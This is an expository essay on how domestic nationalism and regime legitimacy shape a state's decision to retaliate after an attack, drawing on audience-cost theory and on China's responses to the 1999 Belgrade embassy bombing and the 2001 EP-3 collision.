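# Domestic nationalism, regime legitimacy and the decision to retaliate after an attack

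## How an attack becomes domestic pressure to retaliate

A government whose country is attacked has to deal with both the attacker and its own people. Retaliating may provoke a heavier blow, but holding back may expose the leader to a backlash from voters, generals, party rivals or street protesters. Scholars of war and crisis diplomacy have long studied how governments weigh these risks. The question is most pressing after the public learns of the attack, when a small exchange can either end or escalate.

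Retaliation is a harmful act, military or not, that the attacked state presents as its answer to the attack. Restraint is choosing not to reply, or to reply less forcefully than the state could. Domestic pressure is the loss of standing, office or order at home that a leader expects from not retaliating. A crowd outside an embassy is only evidence of that pressure, and a leader may fear a dozen colleagues far more than the crowd. Leaders in a democracy usually expect the loss to come through elections, while those in an autocracy expect it to come through damage to regime legitimacy, the belief among the public and elites that the rulers are entitled to rule.

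Some strategists propose that states deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Whether such sabotage would stay limited depends partly on what the target state's public and elites would demand of their government once they learned of it.

### From disclosure to decision

The public can demand retaliation only once it knows that an attack happened and who was responsible. The victim's government often controls both disclosure and attribution. India's border dispute with China is an example, though it began with road-building rather than a strike. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) recounts that India discovered Chinese roadworks in disputed mountains in 1958 and protested in private. The Indian public learned of the dispute only in September 1959, when Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru released diplomatic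 correspondence, and a furor followed.

Criticism from elites, such as opposition politicians, cabinet colleagues, officers and editors, usually follows public anger but sometimes precedes it. It matters because elites can turn a general mood into an accusation against a particular leader. In 1898, when France encroached on Britain's position on the Nile at Fashoda, the British public demanded strong action as soon as it heard the news. Prime Minister Salisbury was inclined to be more flexible, but hard-liners in his cabinet, especially Joseph Chamberlain, added to the pressure on him.

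Polls from the Iran hostage crisis show the whole sequence. Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran on November 4, 1979. President Jimmy Carter's approval rating rose from 32 percent just before the seizure to 61 percent by early December. This was a rally effect, a rise in support for a leader or state during a foreign crisis, but it came with little support for using force. In late November, 70 percent of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial, and 65 percent disapproved of a rescue attempt.

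Public opinion then shifted toward stronger action. In January 58 percent thought Carter should have taken stronger action. By late March 45 percent were ready to do whatever was necessary, including military action, while 44 percent were not. In April Carter broke off diplomatic relations, declared a full embargo and warned publicly that some sort of military action was the only step left. On April 24 he launched a rescue mission but aborted it before it reached the hostages.

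The public's first reaction to an attack can help the leader. During the Iran hostage crisis, polls from the first month would have been a poor guide to opinion in the fifth, because pressure on Carter grew as one peaceful measure after another failed. The crisis's effect on his reelection bid is less clear than is commonly believed. In November 1980, 8 percent of voters named the hostages as the main influence on their choice, and Carter had been unpopular before the embassy takeover.

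### Four roles for public anger

Protests that precede a retaliatory strike may have caused it or had nothing to do with it. Public anger can play four roles in a leader's decision, and each leaves different evidence.

Domestic pressure forces retaliation when a leader who would have preferred restraint acts because restraint has become too politically damaging at home. A change of course that follows public opinion would be evidence of this. Carter in April 1980, during the Iran hostage crisis, fits this pattern fairly well. Harold Saunders, who served in his administration, recalled a feeling there that "the patience of the American people was running out".

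Domestic pressure serves as a bargaining signal when a leader shows it to the enemy as proof that he or she cannot back down. Salisbury did this at Fashoda by publishing his uncompromising correspondence with the French, and the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss interprets some nationalist street protests in China against foreign states in a similar way.

Public anger can also be a pretext for a response the leader already wanted. Snyder and Borghard, drawing on the historian Neville Maxwell, doubt the common account of the 1962 war between India and China, in which public anger that Nehru had stirred up left him little choice. Nehru held hawkish views throughout, and he chose the crucial forward deployments at the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had died down. On this reading, publicity narrowed his options to the ones he had already chosen.

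Leaders can also ignore public anger. After the failed rescue, 70 percent of Americans said that the attempt had been right and that the United States should try again, but Carter made no further attempt to carry out his threat. Public opinion had helped push him to act a few weeks earlier in the same crisis, so the role of anger has to be judged for each decision rather than for each country.

### Audience costs and the matter of honor

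The best-known theory in this area concerns the domestic penalty for backing down in a crisis, which is a narrower subject than public anger. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses, at every moment, whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation proceeds. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience (a democracy, for example) is always less likely to back down, so its opponent can learn about its resolve from its escalation. Scholars now mostly use "audience cost" to mean the domestic penalty a leader faces for making a public threat and then backing down.

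*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) illustrates the logic with a small game. Leader A can challenge leader B over a prize worth 1. If B resists, A must either fight or back down and face the reaction at home. Suppose that war would be worth −0.3 to A. If backing down is worth −0.1, A will back down, and B can safely resist. If backing down is worth −0.5, A will fight, and B does better to concede unless the prize is worth a war to B as well. A harsher domestic reaction to backing down can therefore strengthen A's position against B.

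Snyder and Borghard looked for this audience-cost mechanism in crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of it. Leaders seldom issue the clear, binding threats that the theory depends on. They warn of grave consequences at an unspecified time, which leaves them a way out. Authoritarian opponents do not calculate a democratic leader's audience costs. Publics care much more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader's actions match the leader's words. They also care about national honor and a reputation for resolve whether or not anyone has made a threat.

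The Suez crisis is a clear case of a leader backing down in public without voters punishing his party. In October 1956 Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel twelve hours to pull back from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. The two governments bombed airfields and landed a small force, then quit under financial pressure from Washington. Just after the cease-fire, 53 percent of British respondents said they agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis. Eden resigned in January 1957, reportedly for health reasons, though some hawks in his party may have encouraged him to go. In 1959 his party enlarged its majority. Few people minded that Eden dropped the ultimatum, because most of the public had never wanted it.

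For a state that has just been attacked, the point about honor matters most, because its leader may have threatened nobody. A leader with no threat to abandon cannot incur an audience cost in the strict sense, but still faces pressure to retaliate. Snyder and Borghard cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who said of the game of chicken that whoever declines a public invitation to play has already played and lost. In Carter's case, humiliation was enough to create the pressure. In early April 1980, before his ultimatum, 71 percent of Americans agreed that the country had been at the Ayatollah's mercy and looked weak and helpless. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints about a gap between Carter's threats to Iran and his actions, although pollsters never asked that exact question.

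A leader who vows revenge on television that night can add an audience cost to this pressure. Doing nothing will then bring punishment both for leaving the attack unanswered and for not carrying out the threat. The leader may therefore have created some of the pressure in the following weeks.

Defenders of the theory reply that the historical record contains few punished bluffs because leaders who would suffer for bluffing avoid it. Experiments get around this problem by assigning the bluff at random, and Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, offered the first direct evidence of this kind. A sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that invades its neighbor and wins. In one version the president stays out, and in the other the president threatens force and then does nothing. Disapproval was 33 percent for staying out and 49 percent for the empty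 threat. Politicians seem to expect this reaction. In interviews with British members of parliament in 2006, 59 percent of those who heard the empty-threat story thought most voters would disapprove, against 15 percent of those who heard the other one, although only 47 members took part in that experiment.

The 16-point gap is the audience cost. Even with no prior threat and an attack on another country, 33 percent of respondents disapproved of the president.

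Later work suggests that the 16-point figure is too high. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for having threatened force in the first place, which they call a belligerence cost. They concluded that earlier experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. Snyder and Borghard suspect that the survey format also inflates the effect, because it points out the broken promise to respondents, which news coverage often does not do. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, notes that the 2007 study never compared the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. The experiments provide strong evidence that audience costs exist, but little evidence about whether they are large enough to make a leader fight.

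Dictators may also have reason to worry about backing down. Tomz asked the British members whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after doing so. Forty-six percent said the democratic leader, 32 percent said the dictator, and the rest saw no difference. Some explained that dictators cannot share the blame, depend on a strongman image, and may lose their lives along with their office. Jessica Weeks has since made the type of autocracy, and whether elites can remove the leader, central to the subject.

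### Do angrier audiences mean more war?

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) estimated that leaders' fear of their own public mostly makes the world less violent. They fitted a repeated game to monthly records of military incidents among 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. In each month a pair is at peace, in crisis or at war, and a country pays a penalty if it de-escalates while its opponent keeps going. They estimated each country's penalty as the value that best fit the observed behavior, then raised the penalties in the model to see what changed.

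A country with a higher penalty starts more disputes in 81 percent of cases, counting each pair of countries once in each direction. It starts more because it will stand firm once a dispute begins, and its opponent will more often yield. The opponent expects this and starts fewer disputes in 84 percent of cases. When the penalty rises for both countries, lasting peace becomes more likely in 80 percent of pairs.

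Their penalty falls on whichever side backs down first, even if that side made no threat, so it suits an attacked state better than the strict definition does. However, they inferred the penalty from what governments did, without measuring public opinion, and the percentages describe changes in the model, not observed ones. Democracies with long-standing rivals have penalties about as large as those of autocracies with legal means of removing the executive, such as China. Voters in places such as South Korea may punish their leaders less for backing down because they know how bad a war would be.

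The peace in these estimates comes from deterring attacks. Once an attack has happened, deterrence has failed, but the other half of the finding still applies, that leaders with more to lose at home are less willing to back down.

### A condition for retaliation

A bit of arithmetic helps to keep the pieces apart. It is an illustration only, since nobody can measure these quantities on a common scale. A leader retaliates when

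**V + D > C**

where V is the military or deterrent value of the reply, D is the domestic cost of restraint, and C is the expected cost of the enemy's answer.

Suppose the military benefit of retaliating is V = 2 and the expected harm is C = 5, so retaliation is a bad idea on military grounds. If domestic pressure to retaliate is D = 4, then V + D = 6, which is greater than C, and the leader retaliates anyway. If the attacker apologizes first and D falls to 2, then V + D = 4 and the leader holds back, even though V and C haven't changed. The apology is a face-saving exit, which lets a leader stop without appearing to yield. A symbolic reply or an ambiguous account can serve the same purpose.

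Public anger forces a leader to retaliate only when V is less than C but V + D is greater than C. In the same example, if V were 6, the leader would strike even without protests, and the crowds would be a pretext. If D were 2, people would be angry, but their anger would not change the decision. A leader who uses anger as a signal wants the enemy to believe that D is 4, whatever its true value, so that the enemy will offer the apology.

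Deaths raise D, because a government can more easily leave the loss of equipment unanswered than the loss of lives. Deaths may also raise V, if failing to respond would invite more attacks. Captives add to C, because a strike may kill them. In December 1980, thirteen months into the Iran hostage crisis, 52 percent of Americans still put the hostages' lives ahead of the nation's honor.

Secrecy lowers D toward zero, because the public cannot punish restraint over an attack it knows nothing about. It can also lower C because, as the political scientist Austin Carson argues, rivals who keep a clash quiet make it easier for each other to stop. But elites who know about the attack can still cause political trouble, and a leak raises D again.

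A symbolic reply changes every term in the calculation. With the original numbers, before any apology, doing nothing leaves the leader at −4 and full retaliation gives 2 − 5 = −3, so the leader would retaliate if those were the only choices. A limited strike on an empty site has a military value of 0.5, while the enemy's expected response subtracts 1 and the remaining discontent at home subtracts another 1. The total is −1.5, which is better than either alternative. The strike counts as restraint because the state could have done more, but the leader can still present it as an answer to the attack. This depends on the enemy recognizing the strike as symbolic and the public not looking at it too closely.

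The condition also assumes that a reply eliminates D, which is true only if the reply works. Most Americans thought Carter was right to attempt the hostage rescue, but after it failed, 62 percent rated his handling of the hostage situation negatively and 72 percent gave him a negative rating for his ability to get things done. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports research in which domestic audiences cared more about a leader's perceived competence than about how well the leader managed the nation's reputation. If so, a leader who doubts that the missiles will hit has less reason to fire them than polls showing public anger would suggest.

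## The bombing of China's Belgrade embassy, 1999

In May 1999, China's leaders had to decide whether to retaliate after American bombs killed three Chinese citizens at their embassy in Belgrade, the capital of Yugoslavia. NATO, the US-led military alliance, had been bombing Yugoslavia since late March to stop Serb atrocities in the province of Kosovo. The Chinese government thought the air war violated Yugoslav sovereignty. With Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan in mind, it did not want foreign intervention in secessionist disputes to become normal.

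The bombs fell shortly before midnight on May 7, 5:45 a.m. on May 8 in Beijing. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported five bombs in *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*. They killed Shao Yunhuan of the Xinhua news agency, Xu Xinghu of Guangming Daily and his wife Zhu Ying, also a journalist, and wounded 21 embassy staff.

American officials called the bombing a mistake and soon blamed an outdated map. Few people in China believed them. Dingxin Zhao interviewed Beijing students in the summer of 1999 for *An Angle on Nationalism in China Today* (2002). Many thought a military with such advanced technology could not have hit the wrong building with five bombs. Many also pointed out that the embassy's site had been open ground four years earlier, so a four-year-old map would have given nobody a reason to bomb it. Others considered even an accident insulting,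 because they thought that if the United States had taken China seriously, it would have marked the embassy on its maps before the first raid.

### Five days in May

Students in Beijing were calling for protests on the morning of May 8, before state television broadcast the news at noon. They put up posters and applied for permission to demonstrate at the US embassy. At about ten o'clock the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, met to decide on a response. According to Paul Godwin's chapter in Scobell and Wortzel's *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress* (2005), the Politburo agreed to condemn the bombing, call for a meeting of the UN Security Council and send an aircraft to bring embassy staff home. It also agreed to provide "guidance" for organized protests at American missions and deploy enough police to keep them orderly.

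By that afternoon tens of thousands of students were marching in Beijing, Shanghai, Chengdu, Guangzhou and other cities. The authorities supplied buses, placards and a marching route, but often only after crowds had formed. Weiss (2008), in *Powerful Patriots*, reports that students at Beijing University had legally registered only five of their eleven major demonstrations. A student union leader there recalled posting student officials all over campus to report any crowd of several hundred. The officials then joined the march, took charge of the university flags and led slogans they had prepared.

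The Chinese authorities nearly lost control of the protests that night. As buses took students back to their campuses, the crowd outside the US embassy in Beijing grew, and people threw rocks, paint bombs and a few Molotov cocktails over the walls. In Chengdu, protesters set fire to the US consul general's residence. Staff at the Beijing embassy destroyed sensitive documents and sent an urgent message warning that protesters would probably break in within hours.

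On its front page on May 9, People's Daily, the party's newspaper, ran a photograph of the protests and reported that the police had approved them. People who had been afraid to take part then joined in. A student official at Tsinghua University, who had been reluctant to go out the night before, now had orders to organize a protest. He chose students to fill his department's quota and arranged bread and water for them.

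The leaders met again that afternoon, by then concerned mainly with domestic stability. On the evening news, Vice President Hu Jintao said that the government "firmly supports and protects" legal protests, but he warned against overreaction and against people who might use the occasion to disrupt public order. On Monday, May 10, buses again brought students and government employees to the embassy district, but the protesters now had to show proof of permission to demonstrate. Universities and workplaces were told to wind the protests down. China also suspended military contacts with the United States and postponed consultations on human rights, arms control, international security and nonproliferation.

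American leaders apologized from the first day. President Bill Clinton called the bombing a "tragic mistake" on television nearly 24 hours after it happened, though he defended the air war. That evening Secretary of State Madeleine Albright took a letter of apology to the Chinese embassy in Washington. On May 10 Clinton said on camera, "I apologize, I regret this." The Chinese media reported the apologies only on May 11, along with appeals to go back to work and study. The timing suggests officials held the news back until they wanted the crowds to go home.

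On May 11 officials stopped several hundred students on their way to the US embassy, told them their march was illegal and threatened to punish them. About half took government buses back to campus. The others refused, and the officials let them continue. By May 12 the streets outside the embassy were quiet.

### The argument over a soft line

The party has published no minutes of these meetings, so outsiders know of the debate from interviews, memoirs and the official press. President Jiang Zemin, who also led the party, was already open to the charge of being soft on the United States. That spring some of his colleagues had opposed Premier Zhu Rongji's planned visit to Washington because NATO had just begun bombing Yugoslavia. Jiang called a Politburo meeting, which decided that a working relationship with the United States and membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) were worth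 the embarrassment. Zhu arrived in April with large trade concessions, but Clinton turned the deal down because he was worried about opposition in Congress.

After the bombing, internet chat room users called Zhu a traitor. The Irish Times, in *Embassy bombing strengthens China's hand in US relations*, described a foreign policy debate in which some senior leaders wanted a strong, nationalistic China able to project power abroad. Some demonstrators said that the United States would never have dared to bomb a Chinese embassy under Mao, which was also a criticism of his successors.

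Jiang still wanted American trade, investment and technology. At a ceremony for the dead on May 13, he called the bombing a brutal act and accused the United States of practicing "hegemonism." He also said China's central task was to build its strength, which required opening further to the outside world. Over the following days, People's Daily carried some articles favoring confrontation and others favoring pragmatism. Godwin takes this as a sign that the leaders were still divided.

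Delay helped Jiang because the United States wanted a quick settlement, and the longer he held out, the tougher he looked to his critics. US Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering was ready to bring a detailed explanation to Beijing in late May or early June, but China postponed his visit, saying public feeling was still too strong. When he came in mid-June, Jiang had left the city, presumably to avoid meeting him. A few days earlier, Vice Premier Qian Qichen had said publicly that China did not want a confrontation.

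Godwin thinks internal politics was Jiang's hardest problem in the crisis. Jiang belonged to a collective leadership and had to satisfy his colleagues as well as the students. But the Politburo decisions Godwin lists include no military measure, so the leaders seem to have disagreed about how hostile China should be toward the United States, rather than about whether to strike back.

### Weiss's theory of protest as a signal

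An elected leader can tell a foreign negotiator that parliament or the voters will not accept a concession. Weiss argues that an autocrat can get a similar advantage by letting people protest against the foreign state. Once a protest begins, others see that it is safe to join, and people who came to denounce foreigners may discover they share complaints about their own rulers. Police can easily stop a few dozen students on the first morning, but large crowds in several cities are much harder to suppress. Making a concession while those crowds are in the streets could turn them against the government.

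A foreign government that understands this danger should expect its opponent to hold firm, and may then make a concession itself. The argument assumes that the foreign government prefers the current rulers to whoever might replace them. Weiss considers this reasonable, because a nationalist uprising would probably bring more belligerent people to power.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a long standoff would do the Chinese government 3 units of harm and quietly dropping its demands would do 1. It will drop them, and the United States can wait for that to happen. If crowds fill the streets, dropping the demands might do 5 units of harm, because the protesters could turn on the government. The government would then prefer a standoff, which gives the United States a reason to apologize. But if officials can send the crowds home whenever they like, dropping the demands still does about 1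 unit of harm, and the protests give the United States no reason to apologize. The protests therefore strengthen the government's bargaining position only if they are dangerous to the government itself.

A government that keeps students on campus to prevent protests gives up bargaining leverage and risks looking weak at home, so its opponent can take the ban as evidence that it wants a compromise. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2014), summarizing Weiss's later book, calls this a credible signal of reassurance. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, applies the theory to the embassy bombing and to the 2001 collision of a US surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter, after which the government prevented protests.

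The 1999 protests could have turned against the Chinese government. Anti-Japanese protests in 1985 had given momentum to the pro-democracy protests of 1986 and 1989, and the tenth anniversary of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square was less than a month away. Two weeks before the bombing, 10,000 supporters of the spiritual movement Falun Gong had surprised the leaders by demonstrating outside their compound. *Bombings, Blood Debts, and Mutual Suspicion* (Origins) notes that the students chanted "A blood debt must be repaid with blood!", a proverb that protesters in Hong Kong had used against the Chinese government in 1989.

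Weiss thinks the leaders accepted this risk because they expected the United States to give way. Clinton favored engagement with China, and after rejecting Zhu's trade deal in April, he had telephoned Zhu to see whether they could still save it. The US ambassador, James Sasser, expressed regret for the bombing within hours. In 2001, by contrast, the leaders faced a new, more hawkish president whom they expected to stand firm. Weiss acknowledges that these judgments are subjective because they depend on what officials privately believed.

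### What American officials concluded

US officials were frightened at first. Sasser, trapped in the embassy, told CBS by telephone that "this whole thing could spin out of control." By the third day, many in Washington thought the Chinese government was staging the protests. Albright cited Hu's speech as evidence of official support. Defense Secretary William Cohen told a Senate committee that there was a difference between "righteous indignation and calculated exploitation," and Senator John McCain said that the Chinese were orchestrating the protests for political reasons.

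Their suspicion hardened the American position on other issues. Diplomats in Beijing were telling reporters that China hoped for easier terms in the WTO talks. On May 12 the US trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, warned China not to link the bombing to the talks and said, "Negotiations don't involve guilt." Two weeks later Stanley Roth, the State Department official responsible for East Asia, told a Senate hearing that the bombing would not change American policy on trade, human rights or Tibet. He said the way China had managed the protests showed it was using them for its own purposes.

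Weiss concludes that the Chinese leaders undermined their own aim. They were so afraid of losing control that they visibly managed the protests, and American officials stopped believing that the crowds threatened the leadership. In the made-up example, the United States came to think that China would lose only 1 after all if it dropped its demands.

Her evidence about American beliefs is good, though much of it consists of public statements by officials who had their own reasons to dismiss the protests. It is harder to show that the protests led to the apologies. Sasser had expressed regret before any protesters reached the U.S. embassy, and Albright's letter offered "sincere apologies" on the first day. Since the United States admitted bombing the embassy, it would probably have apologized even without protests.

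### Steam, manipulation or public opinion

Some scholars think the leaders allowed the protests because forbidding them was more dangerous. In a later article, Dingxin Zhao argued that most leaders feared students would turn on the government if it did not let them demonstrate against the United States. Weiss replies that the government stopped the protests within days and accepted the resentment this caused. That does not settle the matter, because sending the students home on May 11, after they had protested for three days and newspapers had printed an American apology, was easier than keeping them on campus on May 8 would have been. The ban in 2001 is better evidence for her, because it shows that the leaders could prevent protests when they wanted to.

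The disagreement is about whether the government was safer with the students outside the US embassy or shut in their dormitories. If the protests made it safer, they were a safety valve and should not have impressed US officials. The fires and Molotov cocktails of the first night support Weiss's view that the protests put the government at risk, while the buses and bread of the following days support the safety-valve view. The leaders may well have allowed the protests for one reason and then managed them for the other.

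Two studies of opinion found that the public's anger was genuine, and students had called for protests before the official broadcast. Many American commentators nevertheless thought that the government had manufactured the anger. *China's Aging Anxious Autocrats*, an opinion article published at the time on the Washington Examiner's site, attributed an "orchestrated outpouring of hostility" to a regime unsure of its legitimacy. Officials did manipulate the news. *More Than Bombing Roils the Waters of U.S.-Sino Relations*, published in the Los Angeles Times during the crisis, noted that the Chinese media had inflamed the public further by leaving out the American explanations and apologies.

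The political scientist Peter Hays Gries studied letters and other messages that people posted on a Chinese newspaper's website. He concluded that the anger was genuine and that the bombing marked a lasting decline in ordinary Chinese people's opinion of the United States. Zhao objected that people who choose to write to a newspaper are not representative of the wider public.

In August and September 1999, Zhao and his assistants surveyed 1,211 students at Beijing, Tsinghua and People's universities, choosing dormitory rooms at random on each floor, and interviewed 62 people. Seventy-five percent of the students thought the bombing was a deliberate act of the US government, and 78 percent blamed NATO or the US military. Fewer than 4 percent thought it was a technical error. Propaganda explains only a little of these views. Students who followed the Chinese media closely were more likely to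 think the bombing was deliberate, but the correlation was only 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. About 85 percent also got some news of the bombing from Western media.

The students were angry, but when Zhao asked them to rate eight national goals, they put economic goals at the top and "to counteract international hegemony" at the bottom, below even political democracy. Their familiarity with the anti-American writing of the 1990s was almost unrelated to their views of the bombing. Zhao concluded that the protests expressed momentary outrage rather than long-building hostility.

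That conclusion is a little too comforting, because most students probably supported even the lowest-ranked goal. It averaged 2.16 on Zhao's scale, where 1 meant strong agreement and 5 strong disagreement. The students also leaned toward agreeing that American policy toward China aims at opposing communism, with an average of 2.33, and Zhao treats agreement with that statement as a sign of seeing the United States as an enemy. They were also an unusual group, since 44 percent had taken or were preparing for the tests that American graduate schools require. But the ranking helps explain why delay worked for Jiang. Students who cared most about economic growth were unlikely to keep protesting for months while he repaired relations with China's main source of trade and technology.

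If the leaders had followed public opinion, they would have done more. The Irish Times reported many people in Beijing saying that the United States would retaliate militarily if a Chinese missile destroyed one of its embassies, and asking what China was going to do. Sing Pao, a Hong Kong newspaper quoted in The Independent, called for China to recall its representative in the United States. A woman who was a student in Beijing at the time told Weiss that Hu's speech had frustrated her because it asked people to stay calm when the country had just been hit.

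China's leaders did not create the public anger, but they gave it an outlet, perhaps partly to keep it from turning on them, and tried to use it as leverage. The anger affected how they presented their policy and how long they took to settle the dispute, but it did not lead them to respond in a way they thought unwise.

### The settlement, and the replies China never tried

On May 10 Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan gave Sasser China's formal demands for an apology, an investigation, prompt publication of its results, and severe punishment of those responsible. China also wanted NATO to stop bombing Yugoslavia and hoped to gain something in the WTO talks.

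| What China wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A public apology | Clinton apologized on camera on May 10 and spoke to Jiang by telephone on May 14 |
| An investigation and an explanation | Pickering presented the American findings in June, and China rejected them as unconvincing |
| Severe punishment | The CIA dismissed one employee and disciplined six others in April 2000 |
| An end to the bombing of Yugoslavia | NATO refused to pause its campaign |
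| Easier WTO terms | The United States refused in May, and the two sides reached agreement in November |

On July 30 the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the wounded and the families of the dead. In December it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage protesters had done to American missions. China may also have gained slightly from the WTO agreement. The political scientist Susan Shirk, whom Weiss cites, judged that the United States ended up with "somewhat worse terms." But Clinton had regretted rejecting the April deal even before the bombing, so the crisis may have had little to do with that gain.

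China's suspension of military contacts and official dialogues was very mild retaliation. The United States used the human rights talks mostly to complain, so China lost little by stopping them. China later suspended the WTO talks as well, which was a greater sacrifice because it wanted to join, but the talks resumed after Clinton and Jiang met in September.

China did not attack any American or NATO target. Its ambassador stayed in Washington and took the book of condolences to the White House for Clinton to sign. Trade continued. China's strongest diplomatic means of retaliation was its veto in the UN Security Council, and on May 10 Jiang told the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, that the council could not discuss a peace plan while NATO was still bombing Yugoslavia. When the council voted in June on a peacekeeping mission for Kosovo, China abstained and the resolution passed.

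A military reply had little value to China and could have provoked a ruinous response from a much stronger opponent. The apologies, the protests and the months of delay reduced the political damage at home from restraint. Jiang also offered the public a different idea of retaliation. On May 11 Xinhua reported him as saying that the country would "fight back with concrete deeds" by studying and working harder to develop the economy and increase national strength. After 1999 that effort included new weapons programs.

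## The EP-3 collision of 2001 and China's military build-up after both crises

Nearly two years after the Belgrade bombing, a Chinese fighter pilot died when his jet collided with an American surveillance plane, and China's leaders again faced a public that blamed the United States. The leaders demanded an apology, as they had in 1999, but this time they kept students off the streets. They also had something to bargain with, because the damaged American plane and its 24 crew members had landed at a Chinese airfield.

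The US Navy's EP-3 is a slow propeller aircraft that collects electronic signals. A Chinese officer said that American patrols about 50 miles off the coast had risen from 200 a year in 1997–99 to four or five a week by late 2000. By his figures the increase was small, but Chinese officers were losing patience. At a meeting in Honolulu in mid-2000, they warned that the flights were coming too close. The senior American at the meeting replied that the planes were in international airspace and nothing would change. Chinese fighters then began flying closer to the patrols, and in December the United States formally protested after one came within 30 feet of an American plane.

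Both governments accepted that the patrols stayed outside China's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. China claimed a right to refuse military flights over its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles. The United States held that any country's aircraft could fly there.

### Eleven days on Hainan

Shortly after 9 a.m. on April 1, 2001, two Chinese F-8 fighters intercepted an EP-3 about 70 miles southeast of the Chinese island of Hainan. Godwin summarizes the US Navy's investigation, which found that the EP-3 was flying straight and level on autopilot. Lieutenant Commander Wang Wei brought his fighter within ten feet of it and saluted, then came back to within five feet and gestured at the crew. On his third pass he approached too fast, raised his fighter's nose to slow down and hit an EP-3 propeller, which tore his aircraft apart. Wang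 bailed out, but searchers never found him. The EP-3 plunged thousands of feet before its pilot regained control and landed at Lingshui, a naval airfield on Hainan, where Chinese soldiers surrounded the plane.

The other Chinese pilot, Zhao Yu, said the fighters had been 400 meters away when the American plane caused the collision. Godwin rejects the distance but thinks Zhao may have misread what he saw, because the EP-3 swung hard to the left after Wang hit it. The Foreign Ministry blamed the Americans that same night. Godwin suggests that China's leaders may have come to doubt Zhao's story within days, but by then they had publicly demanded an apology. According to CPTV's *25 years ago today, a mid-air collision sparked an 11-day U.S.-China standoff* (2026), the two countries still tell very different stories.

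For about twelve hours nobody senior in Beijing would meet the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher. In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who worked on the crisis, recalls hearing later that most of the leaders had been out planting trees for Arbor Day. When Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong finally received Prueher, he accused the EP-3 of running into the fighter. Prueher, a retired admiral and former naval aviator, told him that a slow plane cannot overtake a fast one.

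President George W. Bush had been in office for ten weeks. In *Remarks on the United States Navy Surveillance Aircraft Incident*, Bush (2001) described the flight as routine surveillance in international airspace and called for immediate access to the crew. On April 3 President Jiang Zemin demanded that the United States take full responsibility and stop its flights near China. The Foreign Ministry called for an apology, using the formal word *daoqian*. An American general did not get to see the crew until around midnight that day.

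Jiang left the next morning for a long-planned tour of Latin America. A Chinese general later told Susan Shirk that Jiang felt free to travel because he had settled early on a limited response. In Chile, Jiang began to soften China's demand for an apology, remarking that when people have an accident, both sides say "excuse me." Weiss points out that the Chinese media translated this as *duibuqi*, a casual expression and a much weaker apology than *daoqian*.

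Johnson remembered the talks as nearly stopping until Jiang came home. This is probably mistaken, since Jiang was not due back until April 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). By April 5 Prueher and Zhou had already agreed on five steps:

1. China would publish a paragraph of regret from a letter by Secretary of State Colin Powell.
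2. The United States would send a formal letter of its own.
3. China would release the crew.
4. The two sides would discuss how to avoid further accidents.
5. They would arrange the return of the plane.

### The letter of two sorries

The formal letter took six days to negotiate. China wanted it to include an apology for the pilot's death and for the unauthorized landing. The United States would not apologize for anything connected with the collision. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Very Sorry’ Proves to Be Key Phrase* said the stalemate ended when his side agreed to put "very" in front of "sorry."

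Prueher (2001), in *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*, asked Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that "we are very sorry for their loss." In English, "sorry" can express sympathy without admitting fault. Prueher was also "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance, a breach of procedure during an emergency, but "very pleased" that the crew had landed safely. He assigned no blame for the collision. He acknowledged that China intended to raise the surveillance flights at a meeting on April 18, but promised no change to them.

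Each government then issued its own Chinese translation. China's version rendered "very sorry" as *shenbiao qianyi*, roughly "to express deep apology," which shares a character with *daoqian*. The American embassy used softer wording. The separate translations let Chinese readers believe that the United States had apologized while American readers believed it had not.

The deal nearly failed on the last day. China asked for a signed letter in advance and for an American signature on a document that blamed the United States for the collision. Prueher refused both. His staff warned he would walk out with the letter if he found Chinese journalists in the room. On April 11 the meeting went as planned, and Tang told him the crew could leave. They flew out the next morning after eleven days in detention.

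China said it was releasing the crew on humanitarian grounds. The news site Sina carried Tang's statement that the United States must take full responsibility and stop its flights, as if the letter had settled neither point. Other Chinese outlets declared a diplomatic victory. Powell had already said on television that expressing sorrow "can't be seen as an apology, accepting responsibility." The letter allowed both governments to end the standoff without losing face because neither disputed the other's version.

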